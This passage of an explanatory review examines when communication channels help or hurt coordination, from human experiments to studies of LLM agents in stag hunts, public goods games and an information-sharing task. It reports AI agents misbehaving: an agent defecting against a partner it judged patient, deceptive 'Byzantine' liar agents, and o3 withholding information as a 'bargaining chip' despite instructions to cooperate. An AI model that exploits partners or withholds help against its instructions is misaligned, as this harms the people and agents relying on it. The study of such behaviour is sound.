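Free messages can also leave players worse off. In the Manchester stag hunt where most promises failed, talk slightly lowered the average joint payoff because some players trusted partners who then hunted hares. Lorè and colleagues found a few settings in which messages made small language models switch actions more often. The simple rule doesn't predict such results, so a tester who sees payoffs fall may assume that the players' interests conflict especially sharply, though a channel can lower payoffs in several other ways.

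### Better teamwork in a wasteful contest

Talking can solve a coordination problem inside each of two competing groups and leave everyone poorer. Suppose two villages apply for the same drainage grant. In each village, two farmers each write half of the application, which is only as good as its weaker half. If the weaker halves took *x* hours in one village and *y* in the other, the first village wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Each farmer in the winning village gets 40, and each hour of work costs a farmer 1.

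If all four farmers work 4 hours, each expects a payoff of 20 − 4 = 16. A farmer who works longer alone gains nothing, because the partner's half is still weak, so both villages can get stuck at 4 hours. Two farmers who can talk may agree to work 10 hours each instead. The table shows what each farmer then expects, with village A's farmers listed first.

| | Village B can't talk | Village B can talk |
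|---|---|---|
| **Village A can't talk** | 16, 16 | 7.4, 18.6 |
| **Village A can talk** | 18.6, 7.4 | 10, 10 |

The villages face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to open a channel. Each village does better with one, whatever the other does, but when both have one, the four farmers' joint payoff drops from 64 to 40 because they work more than twice as hard for the same grant.

Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, tested a contest of this kind, in which two groups spent costly effort and the lowest effort in each group determined that group's strength. Groups whose members could talk among themselves coordinated better and competed more aggressively than groups without communication, and their payoffs fell. Letting members also talk to the rival group made the competition less destructive and raised payoffs. In a tournament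 between teams that could chat electronically, Sutter and Strassmair likewise found that talk within teams raised effort and talk between teams lowered it.

The contest experimenters later let only one of the two groups talk (*Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, 2015). That group coordinated better and worked harder than its rival, but earned no more than groups in contests where nobody could talk. The version published by Cason and colleagues in 2017 adds that groups voted to open channels even though they would have earned more if both had agreed to restrict them.

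A tester who looked only at coordination within the groups would recommend more channels. Looking only at total payoffs, the tester might instead conclude that talk had confused the members or set them against each other, when it had helped them do what they wanted. To find out what went wrong, the tester has to open the channels within groups separately from the channels between groups.

### A public message that spreads alarm

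Talk can also do harm when the speaker wants something different from the listeners. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström modelled two governments that each decide whether to arm, while a third party tries to influence them. The table below illustrates their model with made-up numbers, and each cell shows a government's own payoff.

| | The other arms | The other holds back |
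|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −*c* | 2 − *c* |
| **Hold back** | −6 | 0 |

Each government's cost of arming, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only that government knows it. A government arms regardless of what the other does if its cost is below 2, and never arms if its cost is above 6. If its cost is in between, it wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.

If the other government arms with probability *p*, arming is better when *c* is below 2 + 4*p*. Without messages, both governments use the same cut-off *x*, so *p* is *x*/10. Solving *x* = 2 + 0.4*x* gives a cut-off of 3.33, and each government arms a third of the time.

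A provocateur who knows government A's cost now joins the game. He wants A to arm and B to hold back, and he can make a public statement that costs nothing.

1. The provocateur raises an alarm only when it will change A's mind. Otherwise it would only make B more likely to arm, which he doesn't want.
2. B therefore takes an alarm as a sign that A will arm, and arms too unless its own cost is above 6. The chance that B arms is now 60%.
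3. A expects this, and arms after an alarm if its cost is below 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4.
4. If the provocateur stays silent, B learns that A is not one of the governments that would have armed only after an alarm. Those governments would have held back, so ruling them out makes B more suspicious of A.

With these numbers, the provocateur raises an alarm when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. If he stays silent, the cut-offs are 3.4 for A and 3.5 for B, both slightly higher than without him. The chance that both governments hold back drops from 44% to 36%, and their average joint payoff drops from −2.9 to −3.5. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of government is worse off in such an equilibrium, including the most hawkish.

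The governments can't agree to ignore the provocateur, because his statements reveal something about A. A peace campaigner has no such influence in this game, because he would always choose the more calming message, so the governments learn nothing from it.

A closely related model gives the opposite result when the two governments talk to each other. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström assume that very few governments would want to arm if the other did not. Under some conditions, fear of those few still makes an arms race certain when the governments can't talk, but messages between them can reduce the chance of one to almost zero.

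Messages can be informative here even though every government wants the other to hold back, which is why Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt seems to apply. The fairly tough governments care most about not being caught unarmed, so they send a hawkish message, which makes the other government more likely to arm but removes doubt about what it will do. The very tough and the peaceful send a dovish message. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, the remaining governments can hold back with less fear.

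If governments arm more after a third-party provocateur gets a channel, changing the speaker while keeping the payoffs fixed would show that the provocateur caused the increase. Without that comparison, a tester might conclude that the governments wanted to fight and close every channel, including the direct one that could have helped.

### When a precise message makes payoffs look unfair

A well-meaning speaker can also lower joint payoffs by telling the truth. *Ignorance is Bliss* (Agranov and Schotter, 2012) studies a game in which an announcer has to communicate what they know about the payoffs to players who want to coordinate but disagree about how. Its experiments show that an announcer who wants the highest total payoff may do better with vague or ambiguous messages, which hide how unequal the payoffs are.

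Suppose a friend knows that one of two restaurants would suit Susan much better and the other would suit Roberto. A meeting is worth 13 to the diner whose restaurant it is and 1 to the other, but neither Susan nor Roberto knows which restaurant suits whom. Each expects 7 from meeting at either place, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Even if they choose at random, they meet half the time and their joint payoff averages 7.

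If the friend tells Susan and Roberto everything, they are in a battle of the sexes. In its mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite 13 times out of 14, so they meet only 13% of the time and their joint payoff falls to 1.9. People may do better. In Istanbul, Anbarcı and colleagues found that players with payoffs of 13 and 1 met about 30% of the time without recommendations. At that rate, Susan and Roberto's joint payoff would still be only 4.2, so the friend helps them more by saying only that both places are good.

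The diners in this example believed everything their friend said, but they coordinated less often after precise announcements than after vague ones. A tester who saw only that difference might conclude that they didn't believe the friend. The tester would be right to infer a distributional conflict, but wrong to assume that it would have caused a breakdown if the friend had said nothing. Precise information about payoffs can also help. In York, where it showed who would lose less by giving way, players coordinated more often after announcing it.

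### Private messages among AI agents

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared public and private channels in a public goods game. Five copies of the same model played 20 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A token in the pool therefore returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.32 to the contributor. The agents could send a message to everyone, a message to one other agent, both, or neither.

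Seyedin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026, when several of these were well behind the newest models. They ran five trials for each model and channel. The table shows the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, followed by the average contribution. The joint payoffs are calculated from the average contributions.

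| | No talk | Private only | Public only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 16.6 | 100%, 20.0 | 100%, 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, 9.95 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 12.4 | 100%, 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 97%, 9.7 | 98%, 13.5 | 100%, 15.1 | 100%, 15.1 |
| Gemini | 55.5%, 5.6 | 31.5%, 3.3 | 99.5%, 15.0 | 93%, 18.5 |
| Grok | 4.5%, 0.4 | 77.5%, 12.2 | 95%, 19.0 | 95%, 19.0 |
| Qwen | 0%, 0.0 | 15.5%, 1.22 | 55.5%, 5.25 | 62%, 5.68 |
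| **Average** | 59%, 5.9 | 70%, 9.5 | 92%, 14.5 | 92%, 14.7 |
| **Joint payoff per round** | 118 | 128 | 143 | 144 |

Private talk raised the average joint payoff compared with silence, though by less than public talk did. Only Gemini's joint payoff fell, from about 117 to 110. With a public channel and the same incentives, Gemini cooperated almost every time. A tester who had seen only Gemini's private-channel results might have wrongly concluded that the agents' interests were too opposed for talk to help.

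Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public ones create norms, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation. A private message also reaches only one of the four other agents, so the group may have done worse because most members didn't know what the others planned. An experimenter could check this by sending the same message to all four separately, so that everyone is informed but nobody knows what the others have heard.

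Gemini's decline may also be partly due to chance. In another of the paper's experiments, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time, instead of 55.5%, in what should have been the same silent game. That gap of about 40 percentage points is larger than the 24-point drop under private talk. Private talk looks worse than silence against either baseline, but with five trials and no measure of how much they varied, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

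The results also show why a cooperation rate can't replace the joint payoff. When Gemini had a private channel as well as a public one, its cooperation rate fell from 99.5% to 93%. But its average contribution rose from 15 to 18.5 tokens, and the group earned more.

Private talk can also help some group members exploit others. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018) studied groups in which some members could talk privately, leaving another member out. Those who talked sometimes tricked the excluded member into contributing and then took all the profits. If that contribution was productive, the group's total payoff could still go up.

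### Slow responses

A delay can damage cooperation by giving agents time to exploit each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Both agents in a pair used the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and could change their action every second. The agents did not exchange messages, and each saw the other's action only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. An agent's own changes of action took effect after the same delay. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials at each delay and measured the final 20 seconds.

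Mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, but at 5 and 10 seconds one agent more often defected while the other was still cooperating. In one trial, an agent reasoned that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again.

Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that slow retaliation makes defection more tempting, while very slow retaliation also breaks up the chains of revenge that follow. A simple simulation in which agents mostly copied each other, but defected more often as the delay grew, produced a similar curve. The recovery may also occur because a 60-second game leaves little time for revenge when each response takes 20 seconds to arrive. Longer games would show whether the recovery lasts. The agents were also all assigned the same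 personality, highly agreeable but neurotic and not very conscientious, which probably made them quick to both retaliate and forgive.

A tester who compared only instant responses with a 5-second delay might conclude that the agents had become more selfish, and one who compared only 5 seconds with 20 might recommend slower connections. A tester who looked only at the joint payoff would miss much of the problem. Each agent got 3 when both cooperated, and a defector got 5 against a cooperator. If the cooperator got 0, as is usual with these payoffs, one agent exploiting the other lowered the joint payoff only from 6 to 5.

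### Corrupted messages

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some agents' public reports are wrong. Their main game was a stag hunt with five agents, which succeeded if at least three hunted stag. Each stag hunter got 4 if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while hare hunters always got 2. The agents in each group all used the same language model, one of seven tested, and spoke in turn, so later speakers could read earlier reports.

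The experimenters picked some agents at random and reversed each of their choices after the model had made it. The program showed the reversed choice to the other agents, with a new justification to match, and used it to decide whether the hunt succeeded. The agents didn't know whose choices were reversed.

| Agents whose choices were reversed | Rounds in which the original choices would have succeeded | Rounds that succeeded after the reversals |
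|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

With four agents affected, the success rate was 12%, and most of the failures happened because the program changed the agents' choices. Even if all five agents chose stag, the program would turn four of those choices into hare and the hunt would fail. A careless tester might conclude that the agents no longer trusted each other. The unaffected agents averaged 1.44 points, less than the 2 they could have guaranteed by always hunting hare. If the program had left the choices unchanged, they would have averaged 3.03.

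Trust may still have suffered. Unaffected agents chose stag less often when more of the others were corrupted, and were more likely to choose it after seeing more reports of "stag". But Liu and colleagues never corrupted the reports while leaving the actions alone, so they can't say how much harm false messages would do by themselves. They also had no uncorrupted groups of five for comparison. The instructions told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so the results are weak evidence about agents with selfish goals.

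An experimenter can avoid mistaking a system fault for distrust by recording what each agent chose, what the others saw and what the program carried out. If agents choose well but the program carries out different actions, more reassurance won't repair coordination.

### Whose payoffs count?

A channel can do harm in several ways, so a fall in the joint payoff doesn't show that the agents' interests conflict. Whether it falls at all may depend on whom the tester includes.

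When only one of the two villages gets a channel, its farmers together gain about 5, but the farmers in the other village lose about 17. A tester who studies only the first village will report a success and miss the combined loss of about 12. Someone who also counts the benefit to the office that awards the grant might approve of the extra work if it produces better applications. For the same reason, an employer who runs a tournament between teams might welcome talk within teams and forbid it between them, even though the contestants would prefer the opposite.

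With the numbers above, letting the provocateur speak lowers the two governments' combined payoff by about 0.64. But he gains, and if A's decision to arm is worth more than about 4 to him, the sum of all three payoffs goes up.

Before a communication test, the experimenter should list everyone whose payoff the channel could affect, including those who can't use it, and decide whose payoffs to include in the joint total. Reporting each subgroup's payoff next to the total also shows when some people gain because others lose. For example, if the sales agents of two rival companies could talk, they might coordinate on higher prices, and a test that left out the customers would show an improvement.

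## How do AI agents respond when a channel is added or automated?

To run a communication test on language models, a researcher writes a program that sends each model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds, then reads the model's choice from the reply. If the channel is on, the program first collects a message from every model before sharing any of them, then adds the messages to the prompt for the choice. The researcher repeats the game, often hundreds of times.

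### What is easier and harder than with people

A model can start every run with no memory of the last, whereas a person who has played one version of a game will remember it when playing the other. Researchers can also replay a single decision with one message changed. When Lorè and colleagues did this, even irrelevant text had an effect. Models can also write out their reasoning before they act, though what they write may justify a choice rather than cause it.

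Payoffs are harder to control because a model only reads "10 points" in its prompt, whereas students in a laboratory keep the money they earn. Researchers therefore often give the model a goal, usually to maximise its own score. A model that cooperates anyway may have ignored the instruction, or it may be repeating advice about a famous game from its training data. Lorè and colleagues made such repetition less likely by leaving the names of the games out of their prompts and calling the actions A and B.

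Running one model a hundred times is more like testing one person a hundred times than testing a hundred people. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't cover what another model, or the same model with a reworded prompt, would do. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), which compares free text, numerical messages and silence in four games, uses GPT-4o as its main model because that model had come closest to the predictions of game theory in an earlier comparison. The messages had much the same structure in all four models tested, but the agents' choices could differ from model to model.

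### One-word messages in a stag hunt

In Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (October 2025), talk made a very large difference in a stag hunt for four agents. Each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hares, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. Hunting stag therefore gives an agent a higher expected score if it is more than 30% sure that all three others will do the same. In the version with talk, each agent broadcast a single word before choosing. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

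| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The simple rule works well here. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so nobody gains by lying. One clear word should therefore be enough to reassure the others. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words that don't name an action, such as "together", were less effective. The results are close to those of Cooper and colleagues in 1992, who found that two-way communication raised joint stag hunting among people from 0% to 90%.

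The 0% cooperation rate in the silent game is less reliable than the 96.7% rate in the game with talk. The prompt for the silent game told agents to analyse "the risk of coordination failure", while the prompts for the game with talk asked for a word that would help them coordinate, and then asked whether the others' words showed an intent to cooperate. The two versions therefore differed in their prompts as well as in whether agents could talk. Groups that included pairs of models from the same family cooperated about half the time in silence, perhaps because similar training led them to similar choices.

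Later models may not need messages to coordinate, at least in smaller groups. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, agents hunted stag at high rates in a two-player game without messages. A group of four is harder to coordinate. With Madmoun and Lahlou's payoffs, an agent with one partner would need to be 30% sure that the partner will hunt stag before choosing stag itself, while an agent with three partners who choose independently would need to be 67% sure of each.

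Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game where agents could pay to punish each other. When the pool was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

The reported totals suggest another explanation: the groups with messages may have played fewer rounds than the silent groups. When the multiplier was 4, agents with messages contributed everything, which earns each of them 80 tokens a round if nobody punishes. They averaged 480 tokens, exactly what they would earn in six such rounds, although the game was supposed to last ten. The silent groups' totals are too high for six rounds at the reported contribution rates. If the groups with messages did play fewer rounds, then talk helped those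 with the multiplier of 1.6, who earned about 21 tokens a round, compared with 18 in the silent groups.

To check newer models, Madmoun and Lahlou ran the game with the multiplier of 4 on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. But this doesn't replicate the stag hunt result, because with four players and a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back exactly one token for each token it contributes. It loses nothing by contributing, whatever the others do, yet the agents without messages still didn't contribute.

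### Agents that say "stag" and hunt hares

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (June 2026), El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou returned to the four-player stag hunt with the same four models. They replaced one or two agents with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hares. Computer scientists call such a deceptive component Byzantine. Each version had 20 groups, which played five rounds each. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag.

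| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| One agent that hunts hares half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% |

One permanent liar makes a joint stag hunt impossible, yet over a third of the other agents still hunted stag in the last round, after the liar had let them down four times. The agents facing one liar averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they could have got by hunting hares.

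After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly stopped hunting the stag permanently, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it. In round 5 of one game, Qwen noted that another player had consistently hunted hares, but suggested that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players". This looks like a competence failure, because Qwen did not learn from its partners' broken promises. A tester who measured only cooperation would instead credit Qwen with trusting them.

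GPT-4o's response varied with group size, although El Mir and colleagues describe the two responses as stable types. In groups of four, it gave up on the stag in all 27 games where it faced a liar, but in groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27. It sometimes hunted hares from the first round, before anyone had lied. In one such game, it reasoned that differences in how the agents had capitalised "stag" could be a sign of uncertainty.

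### Telling agents what they can't see

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could read whose messages. In a ring, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, one agent saw every agent's word and the others saw only that agent's word. They told only some groups about the restriction. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
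|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because agents reason about hidden messages, not because they lose information. The ring results support ruling out lost information, since agents who weren't told about the restriction cooperated perfectly with a third of the others' messages missing. But the prompts also differed in other ways. Agents who were told about the restriction read an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" Agents who weren't told didn't learn how many players there were, and the program hid the unseen players' past actions from them.

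The wording alone seems to have had a large effect. Agents in both groups in the first column could read every message, yet the groups' results differed by 30 points. In the game without liars or restrictions, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. Judging by the printed prompts, that version differed from the one that scored 100% only in mentioning that there were four players. With 20 games, the 77% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

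The follow-up had no version without talk, so it can't confirm the rise from 0%. El Mir and colleagues did repeat the main experiments in groups that included GPT-4o and, in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A permanent liar again ended joint stag hunting, and agents in an undisclosed ring again cooperated almost perfectly.

### A channel that works before anyone reads a message

Agents may also change their behaviour just because they know a channel exists. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. An agent's payoff was highest if it attacked alone, lower if neither attacked, lower still if both attacked, and lowest if it was attacked while doing nothing. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, with 20 games per model in each version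 of the game.

Without a channel, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when agents could send public messages. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity. But agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and nearly all attacks in both versions came in the first. The reported averages imply that only about one of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came later, so almost all of the drop occurred before any agent had read a message.

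Writing a message can't explain the restraint either, because agents in the silent version also filled in a message field that nobody else saw. Agents with the channel may have held back because they expected to talk later, which made it worthwhile to keep the game going. Or the description of the channel may have made peace seem like the expected choice. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could announce the same channel in both versions and deliver the messages in only one.

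### Language and personality

If a result depends on the language of the prompt, the payoffs can't fully explain it. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The tests took place in July 2025. The agents played one round or ten, and in the version with communication, each sent a message before every choice. The researchers also gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, which its partner didn't know, because earlier work had found that language models cooperated in classic games more than theory predicts.

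| Effect of talk | Prisoner's dilemma | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | mostly better results | often slightly worse, especially in one round |
| Llama, Arabic | better results | often slightly worse, especially in one round |
| Llama, Vietnamese | worse results | equal or better results |
| GPT-4o | slightly worse in all three languages | less improvement over ten rounds |

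In English and Arabic, Llama's results reverse the simple rule, since talk helped where interests conflict and tended to hurt where the agents needed to settle on an outcome. In Vietnamese they follow the rule more closely. A tester using only one language would have drawn a confident conclusion about Llama's interests that results in another language would have contradicted. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but their results support this only for Llama, and not in Vietnamese.

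Two-way talk may partly explain the poor results in battle of the sexes. Both agents could announce their own favourite, as in Farrell's model, but there was no single-speaker version to test this explanation. In the ten-round games without messages, GPT-4o started with almost complete mismatches, as two copies of a model would if each insisted on its favourite. It then improved considerably, presumably by using the record of earlier rounds. With messages, it improved only slightly.

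Each combination of settings had only ten runs, and the results for battle of the sexes varied widely. Pairs with selfish agents generally did worse in that game. Assigning an agent a personality may also change what it is trying to achieve. If two agents told to be selfish fail to meet, the instruction may have created a conflict that isn't in the payoffs.

### When helping costs nothing

An agent in a stag hunt can lose by trusting its partners. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies agents in a setting without that risk. Ten copies of the same model had 20 rounds to complete office tasks, each of which required four of 100 pieces of information. Every agent started with its own set of pieces and always had two tasks open. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked.

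An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted. Sending a piece cost nothing and earned nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told all agents to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. An agent that followed this instruction would send whatever a colleague asked for, while a purely selfish agent would be indifferent. An agent could also send false values, but only the recipient would lose money.

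Yadav and colleagues measured the most tasks that could be completed with a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task immediately. It completed an average of 204 tasks. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, completed 161, or 79% of that maximum. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

### Automating requests and replies

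Switching the channel on and off would explain little here. An agent that starts with ten random pieces has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of already holding the four it needs for a task, so every model would score close to zero without messages. A low score with messages could mean that agents didn't ask, didn't answer or didn't submit their finished work.

Yadav and colleagues instead automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program requested every missing piece from the agents who held it, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. Payoffs and instructions stayed the same. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the ceiling, and its last column shows how often the agents' private notes contained phrases about withholding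 information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Notes with such phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

The results for o3 show why automating requests and replies separately is better than an on/off test. o3 came close to the maximum score when the program handled replies, so it could ask for what it needed and submit its work. It did no better than before when the program handled requests, so its main problem must have been answering them. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both versions, which suggests a lack of competence. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro answered well and lost more of their output through incomplete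 requests.

The separation isn't as clean as Yadav and colleagues claim, though. When requests were automated, agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3 submitted only 43% of those for which it had every piece, compared with all of them when replies were automated. Some of o3's shortfall therefore came from not submitting tasks it was able to submit, rather than from withholding information.

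The fall in o3-mini's score is even harder to explain by unwillingness. It completed half of the possible tasks when it made its own requests but only 17% when the program made them. An agent willing to answer its colleagues has no obvious reason to refuse requests from a program. With two open tasks per agent, each agent would receive about seven automatic requests in the first round, and more once several agents held the same piece. o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle.

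A recorded reply rate below 100% doesn't prove that agents withheld information either. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was 74% even when the program answered every request, possibly because agents requested the same piece more than once.

### A preference, a habit or confusion?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withheld information strategically, rather than because they misunderstood the task. They base this partly on a search for set phrases in 8,807 of the models' private notes. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Trading terms appeared in o3's notes 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

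These notes are good evidence that o3 was bargaining, but not that it preferred the others to fail. Bargaining made no sense in this task, since every piece of information an agent held back cost the group money and gained the agent nothing. o3 may have picked up the habit from texts in which people trade what they know. Because all ten agents were copies of o3, an agent that asked for a swap was dealing with nine others with the same habit. Testing one o3 agent with nine Gemini agents would show whether o3 still withholds information when everyone else shares freely.

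The prompt may also have confused the agents. As printed by Yadav and colleagues, it tells agents to "transfer" information but never mentions that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," which would be sensible if sending a piece meant giving it away. The directory would have shown that senders kept their pieces, and other models shared freely with the same prompt, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. But it could have started a habit of bargaining that the agents kept up.

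Neither a preference for withholding nor a habit of bargaining explains o3-mini's failures well, because its agents seem to have had no plan to hold out. In the runs that produced its notes, it completed an average of only 27 tasks, far fewer than in the main experiment, and almost none of the notes mentioned withholding or leverage.

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately. In the first, they explicitly told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. In the second, they paid senders a bonus of $1,000 per piece. In the third, they hid public system messages, the agents' own earlier notes and the board showing each agent's earnings. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

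| Model | No change | Exact instructions | Bonus for sending | Earnings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as we would expect if o3 cared only about its own earnings, because the bonus gives it a reason to send. The increase is evidence against the idea that o3 wanted to outdo whoever was asking. A rival would still refuse, because the four pieces for a task earn their senders $4,000 in total but earn the recipient $10,000. The increase is also consistent with confusion, since agents can infer from the bonus that sending is wanted, and it compensates any agent that thinks it is giving something up.

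Even with the bonus, o3 reached only half of the ceiling. An agent that understood the task and was trying to earn money would have answered every request. Exact instructions also nearly doubled o3's output without changing the payoffs. It seems that the instruction to "cooperate with the other agents" either had not made clear that o3 should send information on request or had not been enough to override its usual behavior.

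According to Yadav and colleagues, exact instructions help models that lack competence, and bonuses help models that are unwilling to cooperate. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they classed as unwilling to share based on the automation experiment, both gained more from instructions than from the bonus. Hiding the earnings helped o3-mini most of all, perhaps because the board had encouraged competition. However, that change removed three things at once, so the shorter prompt may explain the improvement instead.

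A learned habit of bargaining explains o3's results better than a wish to see the other agents do badly. Confusion about whether agents lose what they send may have strengthened that habit. An experimenter could test for this confusion by adding a sentence to the prompt telling agents that they keep a copy of whatever they send. If o3 then shared freely, that would mean it had been holding back to protect its own tasks.

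### How far the results carry

Across the eight models tested, general ability had almost no relation to output (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.71). The sharp contrast between o3 and o3-mini fits the paper's title, which suggests that more capable models cooperate less, but Gemini-2.5-Pro was both highly capable and the best cooperator.

Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents to 20 and report that most models then left far more finished tasks unsubmitted. The reported increase seems to come from confusing two measures, because each figure for 20 agents equals the number of tasks completed divided by 400, the maximum for a group of that size. As a share of the maximum for each group size, completed tasks fell only from 79% to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and rose slightly from 17% to 18% for o3. They fell from 65% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest fall, from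 46% to 20%.

All eight models were released in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with more capable ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents share information. The method is easier to reuse, because an experimenter can automate requests or replies for any model without knowing how it works. A repeat on newer models should state in the prompt that senders keep a copy of what they send, and should limit how many requests an agent receives at once. Otherwise, a misunderstanding about copies or a backlog of requests could make a willing agent look unwilling.

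## Why does a null effect not prove that interests conflict?

Suppose the two farmers telephone each other every evening for a week and the ditch is still full of silt. It is tempting to conclude that at least one of them would rather not dig. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Talk cures uncertainty.
2. Talk did not help these agents.
3. So their interests conflict.

Each step in the inference from a null effect to conflicting interests has a weakness. Talk resolves uncertainty only under certain conditions, and small experiments often can't show that talk did not help. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if uncertainty and conflict were the only possible causes of the breakdown, but competence failure is another.

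### What has to go right before talk can help

For a telephone call to get the ditch cleared, one farmer has to say when he will dig, and the other has to understand and believe him. The message has to contain what the listener needs to know, the listener has to act on it, and both men have to be able to do the work. If each of these six conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold only 53% of the time. Disbelief alone can make the call fail, since in a babbling equilibrium listeners ignore every message even when nobody has a reason to lie.

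Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example of a channel that carries the wrong kind of message. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it knows about. The agents learn nothing if they can exchange only these estimates, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they can name them. In a harder version with several specifications, combining probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications themselves gave it in all 60.

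An agent can fail to use a message that contains all the information it needs. Chu and Shen sent one model, Qwen 27B, a compressed table of 1,024 entries that contained the answer to its question. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when they let it reason for longer. Another model, Gemma, often failed at an earlier stage. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the agent that was supposed to request an entry never specified which one.

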